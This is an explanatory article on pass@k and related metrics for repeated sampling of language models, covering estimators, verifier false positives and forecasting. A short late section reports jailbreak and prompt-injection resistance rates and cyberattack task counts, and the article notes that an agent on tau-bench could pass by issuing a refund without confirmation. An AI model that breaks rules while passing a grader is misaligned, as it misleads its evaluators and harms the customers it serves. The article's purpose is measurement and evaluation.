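# Measuring and forecasting pass@k: how success under repeated sampling grows with attempts and model scale

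## What pass@k measures and where it came from

Pass@k (read "pass at k") is the probability that a language model solves a problem in at least one of k independent attempts, averaged over a benchmark's fixed set of test problems. Researchers use it mostly for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Pass@1 is the ordinary score, the share of problems a model gets right on a single try. Scores at larger k show how much more the model solves with more tries.

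### Why a second attempt can succeed

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two attempts at the same problem may therefore diverge at an early token and end as different programs, one right and one wrong. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software draw unlikely tokens more often, while at low temperature it nearly always draws the most likely ones. Under greedy decoding the software always takes the most likely token, so every attempt gives the same answer. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) scored models this way, with one deterministic answer per problem.

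Pass@k also needs a verifier, which marks each attempt correct or incorrect. For a program, this is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. For a mathematical word problem, it can be a comparison with the known final answer. For a formal proof, it is a proof checker, such as the one built into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used all three.

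### From one problem to a whole benchmark

Let p be the success probability, the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. An attempt then fails with probability 1 - p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 - p)^k, and so

pass@k for one problem = 1 - (1 - p)^k

The pass@k of a benchmark is the average of this quantity over its m problems, each with its own p.

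The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next and that no attempt influences another. An agent that reads an error message and tries again is, for this purpose, still making one long attempt. The value of p also depends on much besides the model. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, list what has to stay fixed: the prompt, the sampling settings, the limits on resources, the rule that extracts the answer from the text, and the scorer. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives a small example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's model GPT-5 scored 25% in a run with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% in a run with ten times that limit. (The model had hit the lower limit on only 3% of the problems, so some of the difference was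 probably luck.)

Suppose a benchmark has just three problems, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001.

| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| p = 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.401 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| p = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| Average (pass@k) | 0.184 | 0.470 | 0.696 | 0.877 |

The easy problem adds almost nothing to the gain after ten attempts. Between 10 and 100 attempts, most of the gain comes from the middle problem, and between 100 and 1000, nearly all of it comes from the hard one. The hard problem has a success probability of one in a thousand, so even 1000 attempts have only a 63% chance of solving it at least once. The spread of p in this example is wide but plausible. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short Python exercises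 on which the same model had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

Putting the average success probability, 0.184, straight into the formula overstates pass@k. For k = 10 it gives 0.869, when the right answer is 0.470. This calculation assumes that all three problems have a success probability of 0.184, and none of them does. The easy problem needs only one success, so most of its ten attempts add nothing, and they can't be used on the hard problem. For example, if a model always solves one problem and never solves the other on a two-problem benchmark, its average p is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.999 at k = 10, but pass@k is 0.5 for every k.

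Computing pass@k from the average p across problems can overestimate it but never underestimate it. As p increases, the curve 1 - (1 - p)^k rises steeply and then flattens, and for a curve of that shape the average of several heights never exceeds the height at the average p (Jensen's inequality). The two are equal only when k = 1 or when every problem has the same p.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@10 scores, depending on how their success probabilities are spread across the problems. In tests of quantum programming, *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026) found that the strongest models gained at most about 6 percentage points from pass@1 to pass@5, while models specialised in quantum code gained up to 38.

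Many papers instead use the term coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt has solved. In any single run of the three-problem benchmark, coverage can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one. Its expected value after ten attempts is 0.470, which is pass@10. Brown and colleagues treat the two terms as equivalent. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prefer the term average success rate, because "coverage" suggests that each problem is either solved or not after k attempts. Brown and colleagues point out that a model giving every possible sequence of tokens some probability would reach full coverage with unlimited attempts. The important measure is therefore how fast coverage rises within a practical number of attempts.

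### From pseudocode search to a standard metric

Pass@k is usually traced to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), a paper on turning pseudocode, which describes a program line by line in ordinary English, into working C++. A translation model proposed up to 100 candidate lines of code for each line of pseudocode. A search procedure then combined the candidates into whole programs, compiled each one and ran it on test cases until a program passed or the search reached its limit on trials. With a limit of 100 trials, the best method succeeded on 44.7% of the examples, compared with roughly 25% for the top-ranked translation alone.

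They called their measure "success rate at B", where B is the number of trials. It differed somewhat from today's pass@k. The search tried combinations from most to least probable and never repeated a program, and the better versions used compiler errors from failed trials to guide later ones. The trials were therefore not independent, so the formula 1 - (1 - p)^k does not describe them. The idea of judging a system by whether it produces a working program within a fixed number of tries carried over to pass@k.

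Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave the metric its present form. To test Codex, a GPT model they had trained further on public Python code from GitHub, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. Drawing exactly k attempts and checking whether any passes gives a noisy score, so they drew 200 attempts per problem and computed pass@k from the number of successes, using an estimator that is now routine. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems at k = 1 and 72.3% at k = 100 (the paper's abstract gives 70.2% for the second figure). Chen and colleagues released the problems and the scoring code, and *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) calls the approach the de facto standard for evaluating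 code generation. The original tests let some wrong programs through, so a later version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 generated tests per problem.

As pass@k spread beyond short functions, a single attempt came to include more work. Brown and colleagues applied the metric to SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. Each attempt was an entire session in which a model used software tools to navigate and edit a code base. Coverage rose from 15.9% with one session to 56% with 250. Theorem proving changed similarly, as the researcher Jason Rute explained on the Lean community's forum in the thread *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos ?* (Xue, 2026). Some groups use k to count independent runs of an agent, even if each run makes thousands of calls to a model. Others write something like pass@64*1000, for 64 runs of up to 1000 calls each. Rute gave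 the example of two provers that had similar methods and comparably large budgets but vastly different values of k on a public leaderboard.

### Counting computation

Since attempts differ so much in size, it often helps to count arithmetic operations too. Training compute, C, is the number of operations used in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. For a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, also called weights) and D tokens of training text, C is about 6ND. *CWM* (2025) explains where the 6 comes from. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Training also requires calculating how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as many operations, or another 4N per token.

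Inference compute is the compute a model uses to produce answers. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it takes about 2N operations per token. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses this approximation with the one for training compute to compare the compute needed to train a model with the compute needed to run it.

The largest model in the openly available Pythia family has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or 2.16 × 10^22, operations. Generating a 1000-token attempt with this model takes about 2 × 12 billion × 1000, or 2.4 × 10^13, operations. Ten thousand attempts on each of 128 problems would therefore take about 3.1 × 10^19 operations, roughly a seventh of one percent of the training compute. That is a small addition for the developer, but it may not be cheap for an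 outside researcher, who has to pay for the attempts. The estimate of 2N operations per token also leaves out computation that grows with the length of the preceding text. Brown and colleagues include this computation, which can matter for very long answers.

### Power laws and logarithmic axes

Forecasts of model performance rely heavily on power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell in proportion to N^(-0.076) when training data was plentiful, where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of the parameters therefore multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and halving the loss by increasing size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

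On ordinary axes, a power law is a curve that drops fast and then seems to flatten. On logarithmic axes, where 1, 10, 100 and 1000 are equally spaced, it becomes a straight line whose slope is the exponent. A straight line is easy to extend, which makes it convenient for forecasting but also a little risky, because many curves look straight over a short enough range.

If each independent attempt solves a problem with probability p, the chance that the problem remains unsolved after k attempts is (1 - p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.05, this chance is 0.60 after 10 attempts and 0.006 after 100. A power law such as k^(-0.5) would give 0.32 and 0.10. On log-log axes, the exponential bends downward more and more steeply, while the power law is a straight line. The average failure rate across a whole benchmark is often closer to a power law, even though no single problem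 follows one.

### More attempts or a larger model

Forecasting pass@k can mean predicting how it changes with more attempts from the same model, or with a larger model and the same number of attempts. The HumanEval results of Chen and colleagues cover both cases.

| Codex model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| 2.5 billion parameters | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
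| 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

The number of attempts increases from left to right and the number of parameters from top to bottom. The smallest of these three models scores higher with 100 attempts than the largest does with one.

Forecasting pass@k beyond the number of attempts already run requires estimating how many of the unsolved problems have a small chance of success on each attempt and how many the model has practically no chance of solving. Epoch AI tried this with 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, but each doubling of the runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 percentage points at first to 1.5 at the end. Epoch AI roughly guessed that the curve would level off below 50%. To check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems,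 and every attempt failed.

That ceiling applied only to GPT-5, and running GPT-5 more times could not have shown how later models would perform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, which is harder than the Tiers 1–3 used to test GPT-5, so the two results do not belong on one curve. Even scores on the same tiers should be compared carefully, because a June 2026 revision corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

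Forecasting downward in the table requires results from several models of different sizes. For instance, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, predicted the pass rates of the largest Pythia model from those of models trained with less compute. But the two directions are not independent. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted HumanEval pass rates with one formula in both training compute and k. The formula needed a term combining the two, because models with more training compute gained faster from additional attempts. A small model's gain from a hundred attempts is therefore not enough to predict a large model's gain.

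## Choosing between pass@k and other metrics for repeated attempts

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a mathematician looking for a formal proof, because a proof checker can identify a correct attempt and the failed ones only use computing time. An airline whose booking agent handles the same kind of request thousands of times needs a different metric, because every failure reaches a customer. Other metrics differ from pass@k in how many attempts must succeed or in how the system selects the attempt it submits.

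| Metric | A problem counts as solved if | Formula for one problem | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | at least one of k attempts succeeds | 1 - (1 - p)^k | search with a dependable verifier |
| pass^k | all k attempts succeed | p^k | services that must work every time |
| G-Pass@k | at least a share τ of the k attempts succeeds | sum of C(k, j) p^j (1 - p)^(k - j), for j from τk (rounded up) to k | partial reliability |
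| Cover@τ | p is at least τ | 1 if p ≥ τ, otherwise 0 | comparing breadth with reliability |
| Majority voting | the most common of k answers is correct | depends on how the wrong answers are spread | short answers, no verifier |
| Best-of-k | the attempt with the highest score is correct | depends on the scoring model | open-ended answers, no verifier |
| n@k | at least one of n attempts, chosen from k, succeeds | depends on how the system chooses | a limited number of submissions |

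Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts out of k. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

### Requiring every attempt to succeed

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated shop or airline customer. Yao and colleagues argued that pass@k suits tasks like programming, where extra attempts help to discover a solution, but that customer service needs consistency. On the three-problem benchmark with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001, the two metrics are equal at k = 1 and diverge quickly as k grows.

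| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 0.184 | 0.283 | 0.400 | 0.470 |
| pass^k | 0.184 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.0003 |

Nearly all of the pass^10 score comes from the easy problem, and even that problem has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten successes in a row. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n attempts with c successes as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes.

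Putting the average success probability into the formula underestimates pass^k, whereas it overestimates pass@k. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at τ-bench's 115 shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If its success probability had been 0.61 on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded almost every time on a fair number of tasks and much less often on others.

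*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) compares a model that has a success probability of 0.5 on every problem with one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. At k = 10, the first has a pass@k of 0.999 but a pass^k of 0.001, while the second scores 0.5 on both. Which model is better depends on whether the user can discard failed attempts.

### Thresholds between one success and all of them

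Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a fraction τ of k attempts succeed. Setting τ to 1 gives pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed, and letting it approach zero gives pass@k, which requires only one success. With τ = 0.5 and k = 10, the three-problem benchmark scores 0.208. Almost all of that comes from the easy problem, which has a 62% chance of at least five successes in ten attempts. Liu and colleagues also define a single summary number, mG-Pass@k, which averages G-Pass@k over the thresholds above one half.

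They drew 48 attempts per problem on LiveMathBench, their collection of competition and examination mathematics. DeepSeek R1, the steadiest model in the comparison, scored 83.6% when half of 16 attempts had to be correct and 69.5% when all 16 did. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 18.2% to 4.5%. On one set of hard competition problems, the model QwQ-32B-Preview had a pass@16 of 88.4%, but it solved only 27.3% with greedy decoding and 11.7% when all 16 attempts had to be correct. (The greedy scores on that set are all multiples of one eleventh, so it probably has very few problems.)

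Cover@τ, from Dragoi and colleagues, drops the number of attempts from the definition. It is the share of problems whose success probability is at least τ. For the three-problem benchmark it is 1 at τ = 0.001, two thirds at τ = 0.05, one third at τ = 0.5 and zero at τ = 0.8. The whole curve determines pass@k:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 - τ)^(k - 1) Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

Pass@k is thus a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weights that follow a Beta(1, k) distribution. At k = 1 the weights are equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 100, more than 99% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.05, so two models whose curves differ only above 0.05 have almost the same pass@100, even if one is much more reliable. For pass^k, the weights are kτ^(k - 1), which concentrate near τ = 1 as k grows.

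Evaluators don't know p exactly, so they have to use the observed share of successes. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) points out that with k attempts at a problem, the problem meets any threshold of 1/k or less if at least one attempt succeeds. A Cover@0.05 score computed from ten attempts is therefore the same as coverage after ten attempts.

### Choosing an answer without an answer key

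On a benchmark, hidden tests or an answer key identify the successful attempt. Someone with a new problem has no answer key, so pass@k equals the performance they get only if they have a verifier that can find the correct attempt among the k. Otherwise pass@k is an upper limit, and how far their performance falls below it depends on how they choose an attempt.

Majority voting needs no verifier. The system collects k answers and returns the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method for language models, using 40 attempts per problem. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), majority voting raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

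A vote can be right even when most attempts are wrong. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over many values, the correct answer will usually get the most votes. But if it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote among 11 attempts is correct only 25% of the time, compared with 40% for one attempt, while pass@11 is 99.6%. As attempts increase, the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer, as *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) also found in experiments. Voting therefore can't recover the rare successes that raise pass@k at large k.

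Best-of-k uses a second model, often called a reward model, to score each attempt, and returns the attempt with the highest score. This works for essays and programs as well as short answers. Its weakness is that every additional attempt is another chance to produce a wrong answer that the scoring model overrates. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) proved in *Best-of-Majority* that on some problems, if the scoring model's average error stays fixed, this keeps the method's shortfall from going to zero however many attempts the system draws. The average is taken over the answers the model tends to give, so a rare answer can have a very wrong score without changing the average much. They therefore discard rare answers first and score only the frequent ones. They proved that this combination doesn't get worse with more attempts, although the number of attempts it needs grows roughly as 1/p, which means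 thousands for a problem with p = 0.001.

Programming contests allow several submissions but penalise wrong ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which describes DeepMind's contest programming system, defines n@k as the share of problems solved when a system draws k attempts and submits n of them. (Here n counts submissions, whereas in most formulas for pass@k it counts the attempts drawn.) n@k would equal pass@n if the system chose its submissions at random, and pass@k if it included a correct attempt whenever one existed. On the three-problem benchmark, 1@10 would therefore lie between 0.184 (pass@1) and 0.470 (pass@10) for any selection method that is no worse than chance.

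AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem and submitted at most ten. It first ran every program on the examples in the problem statement and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99% of the programs but could still leave tens of thousands. A separate model then wrote new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. This is a form of majority voting that compares programs by their outputs, because their text rarely matches. AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the held-out problems this way.

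### When the verifier accepts wrong attempts

A proof checker such as Lean's accepts only valid proofs, so a system can keep trying until one passes and then rely on that proof. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express the intended theorem. Unit tests give weaker assurance because they cover only the inputs their writer thought of.

Li and colleagues checked by hand how often programs that pass a benchmark's tests are wrong. For each of several benchmarks, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one passing program for each. On HumanEval, 30% of these programs were wrong, and on APPS, a larger set of programming problems, 60% were. On their own contest problems, 62% were wrong at first. After they removed poorly tested problems and generated more tests, bringing the average to about 204 per problem, 4% of the passing programs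 were wrong, and 46% were either wrong or too slow.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed why this puts a cap on what repeated attempts can gain. Suppose a system draws attempts until one passes the tests, and returns that one. Let f be the probability that a wrong attempt passes, and assume that every correct attempt passes. A single attempt is then correct and passes with probability p, or is wrong and passes with probability (1 - p)f. Therefore

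chance that the returned attempt is correct = p / (p + (1 - p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Making more attempts makes it more likely that at least one will pass, but it doesn't make an attempt that passes more likely to be correct.

Stroebl and colleagues put f at 0.25 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Applying that value to the three-problem benchmark gives the following results after ten attempts.

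| Problem | Some attempt passes the tests | Some attempt is correct | The first passing attempt exists and is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.800 |
| p = 0.05 | 0.966 | 0.401 | 0.168 |
| p = 0.001 | 0.944 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Average | 0.970 | 0.470 | 0.324 |

An evaluator who trusted these tests would report a pass@10 of 0.970, but the true value is 0.470. A user who took the first program to pass the tests would get a correct one 32.4% of the time, and unlimited attempts would raise that rate only to 32.6%.

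The main experiment used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, along with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests were used to judge whether programs were actually correct. Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 attempts per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. Models with lower single-attempt accuracy had a larger share of passing programs that failed the extended tests, and the relationship was nearly linear. Several weak models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first try. Most of the effect came from problems with poor original tests.

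They also accounted for the harm done by wrong programs, giving 1 point for each correct program and deducting between 0 and 8 for each false positive. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even when computation carried no penalty. Their simple theoretical model helps explain why. For Llama 3.1 8B, it treats 58% of problems as easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest as hard, with p = 0.13. One rejected attempt lowers the chance that the problem is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%. On a hard problem, an attempt has a 13% chance of producing a correct program and about a 22% chance of producing a false positive, so continuing loses points on average once the penalty for a false positive exceeds about 0.6 points.

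The cap disappears when f is zero, as with a sound proof checker. It also doesn't matter when the target lies below it, as it does for many pairs of a weak and a slightly stronger model. Better tests raise the cap. Lowering f from 0.25 to 0.01 lifts it from 0.326 to 0.640 on the three-problem benchmark. A system can also do more than return the first passing program, such as vote among the programs that pass, but Stroebl and colleagues did not test such methods. Their measured rates are old because their models date from 2024 or earlier, but the formula applies to any model.

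False positives matter most at large k, where most of the gain in pass@k comes from problems with a very small success rate per attempt, p. On those problems, even a strict verifier may accept too many wrong attempts. When p = 0.001 and the verifier's false positive rate f is 0.01, about 91% of the passing attempts are wrong. Measuring pass@1000 therefore requires a verifier with f well below 0.001.

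### Answers short enough to guess

Final-answer mathematics benchmarks compare a model's number with an answer key. Even when the key is correct, a wrong argument can end in the right number. Answers to the AIME, an American school competition that many laboratories use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing uniformly at random would succeed with probability 0.001 per attempt and give a pass@1000 of about 63%, the same as for the hard problem on the three-problem benchmark. Real models don't guess uniformly and may favour plausible numbers, which can make guessing more or less successful.

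Dragoi and colleagues found a more extreme case in a set of probability questions, on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 1 at 8,192 attempts. The test set had only 30 different answers, so picking among them at random would give a pass@100 of about 97%. On a harder version of the questions, the model's Cover@τ was high for thresholds below 0.01 but dropped sharply by 0.025.

They conclude that pass@k at large k is a misleading measure of what a model can solve by reasoning. This objection is sound for short numerical answers, where a pass@k curve is more informative next to the curve that guessing would produce. But a low success probability does not show that a model was guessing. A Lean proof found once in a thousand attempts can still be valid, and a Cover@τ threshold of 0.025 would discard it along with the lucky guesses. An alternative metric, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt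 only if its reasoning is also correct. This requires a human or automated judge to check the reasoning, which can also produce false positives.

### Agents and the size of an attempt

An agent's attempt is its whole session, which in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) includes the states of its environment and any conversation with a user. The evaluator has to restore the database or code repository to its starting state before each new attempt, or the attempts won't be independent. Milletarì and Kundu use pass@1 for typical performance, pass@k for whether the agent can succeed if it retries, and pass^k for whether success is reproducible. All three use the same data, so an evaluator who has run each task several times can report them together.

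Pass@k makes sense for an agent only if failures are harmless. A coding agent can discard a bad edit, but an airline agent can't easily undo cancelling the wrong flight. Pass^k remains common for such tasks, and *CAST* (2026) used it to score agents on τ-bench. False positives also affect pass^k. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent could break the shop's rules by issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

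Agents' attempts vary greatly in size, so some evaluators compare coverage at a fixed total cost. Others use PASS@(k,T), which limits the number of attempts to k and the rounds of interaction in each attempt to T.

A more basic mistake is to count unit tests as attempts. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in a different paper called *Beyond Pass@k*, give the example of two agents that each submit one program. The first program passes four of its ten tests and the second passes two of five. With the number of tests as n and the number passed as c, the usual pass@5 estimator gives 0.976 for the first program and 1.000 for the second, although each agent made one attempt and failed. The 0.976 is the chance that five tests drawn at random from the ten include at least one that the program passes. Tests of a single program are also not independent, since one bug can make many of them fail.

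In synthetic data with eight attempts per task, the mistaken method gave an average pass@5 of 0.966, and the correct one gave 0.042. The size of the gap depends on how Jiang and colleagues built the data, but a small trial on real software problems showed a gap in the same direction. On five tasks from a single code base, an agent's changes passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully solved only one task. Jiang and colleagues call the corrected metric reliability@k, which is a little confusing because it is ordinary pass@k, which needs only one success, and is unrelated to pass^k.

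### Two examples from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model. Automated attackers had up to n attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded only if it avoided unsafe assistance in all of them. This is the pass^k requirement for the model and pass@k for the attacker, who needs only one success, so the two scores add up to 1. However, the attackers adapted to the model's replies, so p^k does not describe the curve. The results can be used to compare models facing the same attackers with the same budget, but not to determine what would happen with a larger budget. The test also left out the additional safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

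OpenAI instead reports an average per query for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or document to take over an agent. On this pass@1 measure, the model resisted 99.79% of the attacks, up from 96.23%. If attacks were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would be 81% at the newer rate and 2% at the older one. Differences in strength between real attacks would raise the true figure, while attackers learning from failure would lower it. We can't tell from the average alone which effect is larger.

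The UK AI Security Institute published success counts from its tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model completed one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Readers can use such counts to estimate whichever metric they need, for any k up to 10. For Cooling Tower, the estimated pass@3 is 0.71 and the estimated pass^3 is 0.008. Both estimates are rough, because 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a success probability from about 0.07 to 0.65.

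## Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Evaluators never know a model's true success probability, so they estimate pass@k from counts such as Cooling Tower's three successes in ten attempts. The usual method, from Chen and colleagues, has five steps.

1. Fix the settings, the values of k and the number of attempts per problem, n, which must be at least as large as the largest k.
2. Draw n independent attempts at every problem.
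3. Run the verifier on each attempt and count the successes, c, for each problem.
4. For each problem, compute 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k). If fewer than k attempts failed, the result is 1.
5. Average the results over the m problems.

With n = 10 attempts, c = 2 correct attempts and k = 5, the estimate is 1 - C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 - 56/252 ≈ 0.778. The same ten attempts give an estimate for every k from 1 to 10. The formula is undefined for k above n, so an evaluator needs a forecast instead.

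Fixing n in advance matters. If an evaluator instead draws attempts until one succeeds and reports 1/n as the success rate, the average report for a problem with p = 0.05 is 0.158, about three times the true rate. The estimate is too high because an early success ends the run before failures can accumulate.

### Why the estimate is right on average

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n attempts, and C(n - c, k) is the number of ways to pick k failures. The formula therefore gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success.

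Any of these groups, if chosen before anyone looks at the results, contains a success with probability 1 - (1 - p)^k, because its k attempts are independent. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the groups overlap, so the expected share of groups with a success is also 1 - (1 - p)^k. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that a single evaluation may come out too high or too low, but the average over many repetitions would approach the true value.

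Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the one-problem formula underestimates pass@k on average when k > 1. In the example, it gives 1 - 0.8^5 = 0.672 instead of 0.778. With p = 0.5, n = 3 and k = 2, the true pass@2 is 0.75, but this method gives about 0.667 on average.

| Successes (c) | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
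| 2 | 3/8 | 1 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.750 | 0.667 |

The shortcut is equivalent to drawing k attempts with replacement from the n recorded ones. The same failure can therefore be drawn more than once, whereas a real new attempt would have had another chance to succeed. Milletarì and Kundu make this point about the corresponding shortcut for pass^k, which overestimates it on average.

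Jensen's inequality gives the same result, but the direction of the bias is easy to mix up. Averaging p across problems before applying the formula overstates pass@k because it ignores how p varies between problems. Applying the formula to c/n for each problem understates pass@k because the formula is concave in p, so random error in c/n lowers the estimate on average.

The shortcut underestimates pass@k most when successes are rare, as they are on the problems that matter most at large k. For a problem with one success in n attempts, the unbiased estimate is k/n. With n = 200 and k = 100, that is 0.5, while the shortcut gives 0.394.

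The shortcut's main problem is bias, not the excessive variance that *QuestA* (2025) criticizes. In the small example, its variance is slightly lower than the unbiased estimator's (0.093 against 0.104). Averaging over 100 such problems reduces the random error of either method to about 0.03, but the shortcut's estimate is still 0.083 too low on average, however many problems there are.

### Computing the ratio

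The numbers of groups get very large. With n = 2000 and k = 1000, C(n, k) has about 600 digits, too many for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Most of the factors cancel, though, which leaves

C(n - c, k) / C(n, k) = product of (1 - k/i), for i from n - c + 1 to n

This product has only c factors. For n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, it is (1 - 5/9)(1 - 5/10) = 0.222, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.778 again. Chen and colleagues published a short script that multiplies the factors one by one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives an equivalent version with k terms, which sums log(n - c - i) - log(n - i) for i from 0 to k - 1 and exponentiates the result. If fewer than k attempts failed, that version takes the logarithm of zero, so the program has to check for this case and return 1.

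### How far off one estimate can be

When k = n, there is only one group, so the estimate for each problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. For a problem with p = 0.05, the true pass@10 is 0.401, but an estimate from ten attempts is either 0 or 1, so its standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 0.49.

More attempts help because they supply many different groups of ten. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance for one problem:

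variance = sum of w(r) [(1 - p)^(2k - r) - (1 - p)^(2k)], for r from 1 to k

Here w(r) = C(k, r) C(n - k, k - r) / C(n, k) is the probability that two groups picked at random share exactly r attempts. Two such groups contain 2k - r different attempts, which all fail with probability (1 - p)^(2k - r). If the groups shared no attempts, that probability would be (1 - p)^(2k). The variance is the average difference between these two probabilities, weighted by w(r). For p = 0.05 and k = 10, the standard error falls from 0.49 with 10 attempts to 0.33 with 20 and 0.22 with 40.

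*MaP* (2025) uses a simpler approximation, the delta method, which replaces the curve with its tangent at p and gives a variance of about k²p(1 - p)^(2k - 1)/n. In the same example, it gives standard errors of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.22, so the approximation is poor at n = k and good by n = 4k.

Both formulas require p, which evaluators have to estimate as c/n. For a problem with no successes, this estimate makes the calculated error zero, even though the true p may be well above zero. A hard benchmark can have many such problems, and error bars calculated this way will be too narrow.

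Estimates at different values of k also share errors because they use the same attempts. One success in 20 attempts gives 0.05 at k = 1, 0.25 at k = 5, 0.5 at k = 10 and 1 at k = 20. If that success was lucky, all of these estimates are too high. On the three-problem benchmark, 20 attempts have a 2% chance of solving the hard problem. A single success would add 0.167 to the benchmark's estimated pass@10, although the hard problem's true contribution is 0.003. An estimated pass@k curve always looks smooth, even when the estimates are imprecise.

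### More problems or more attempts per problem

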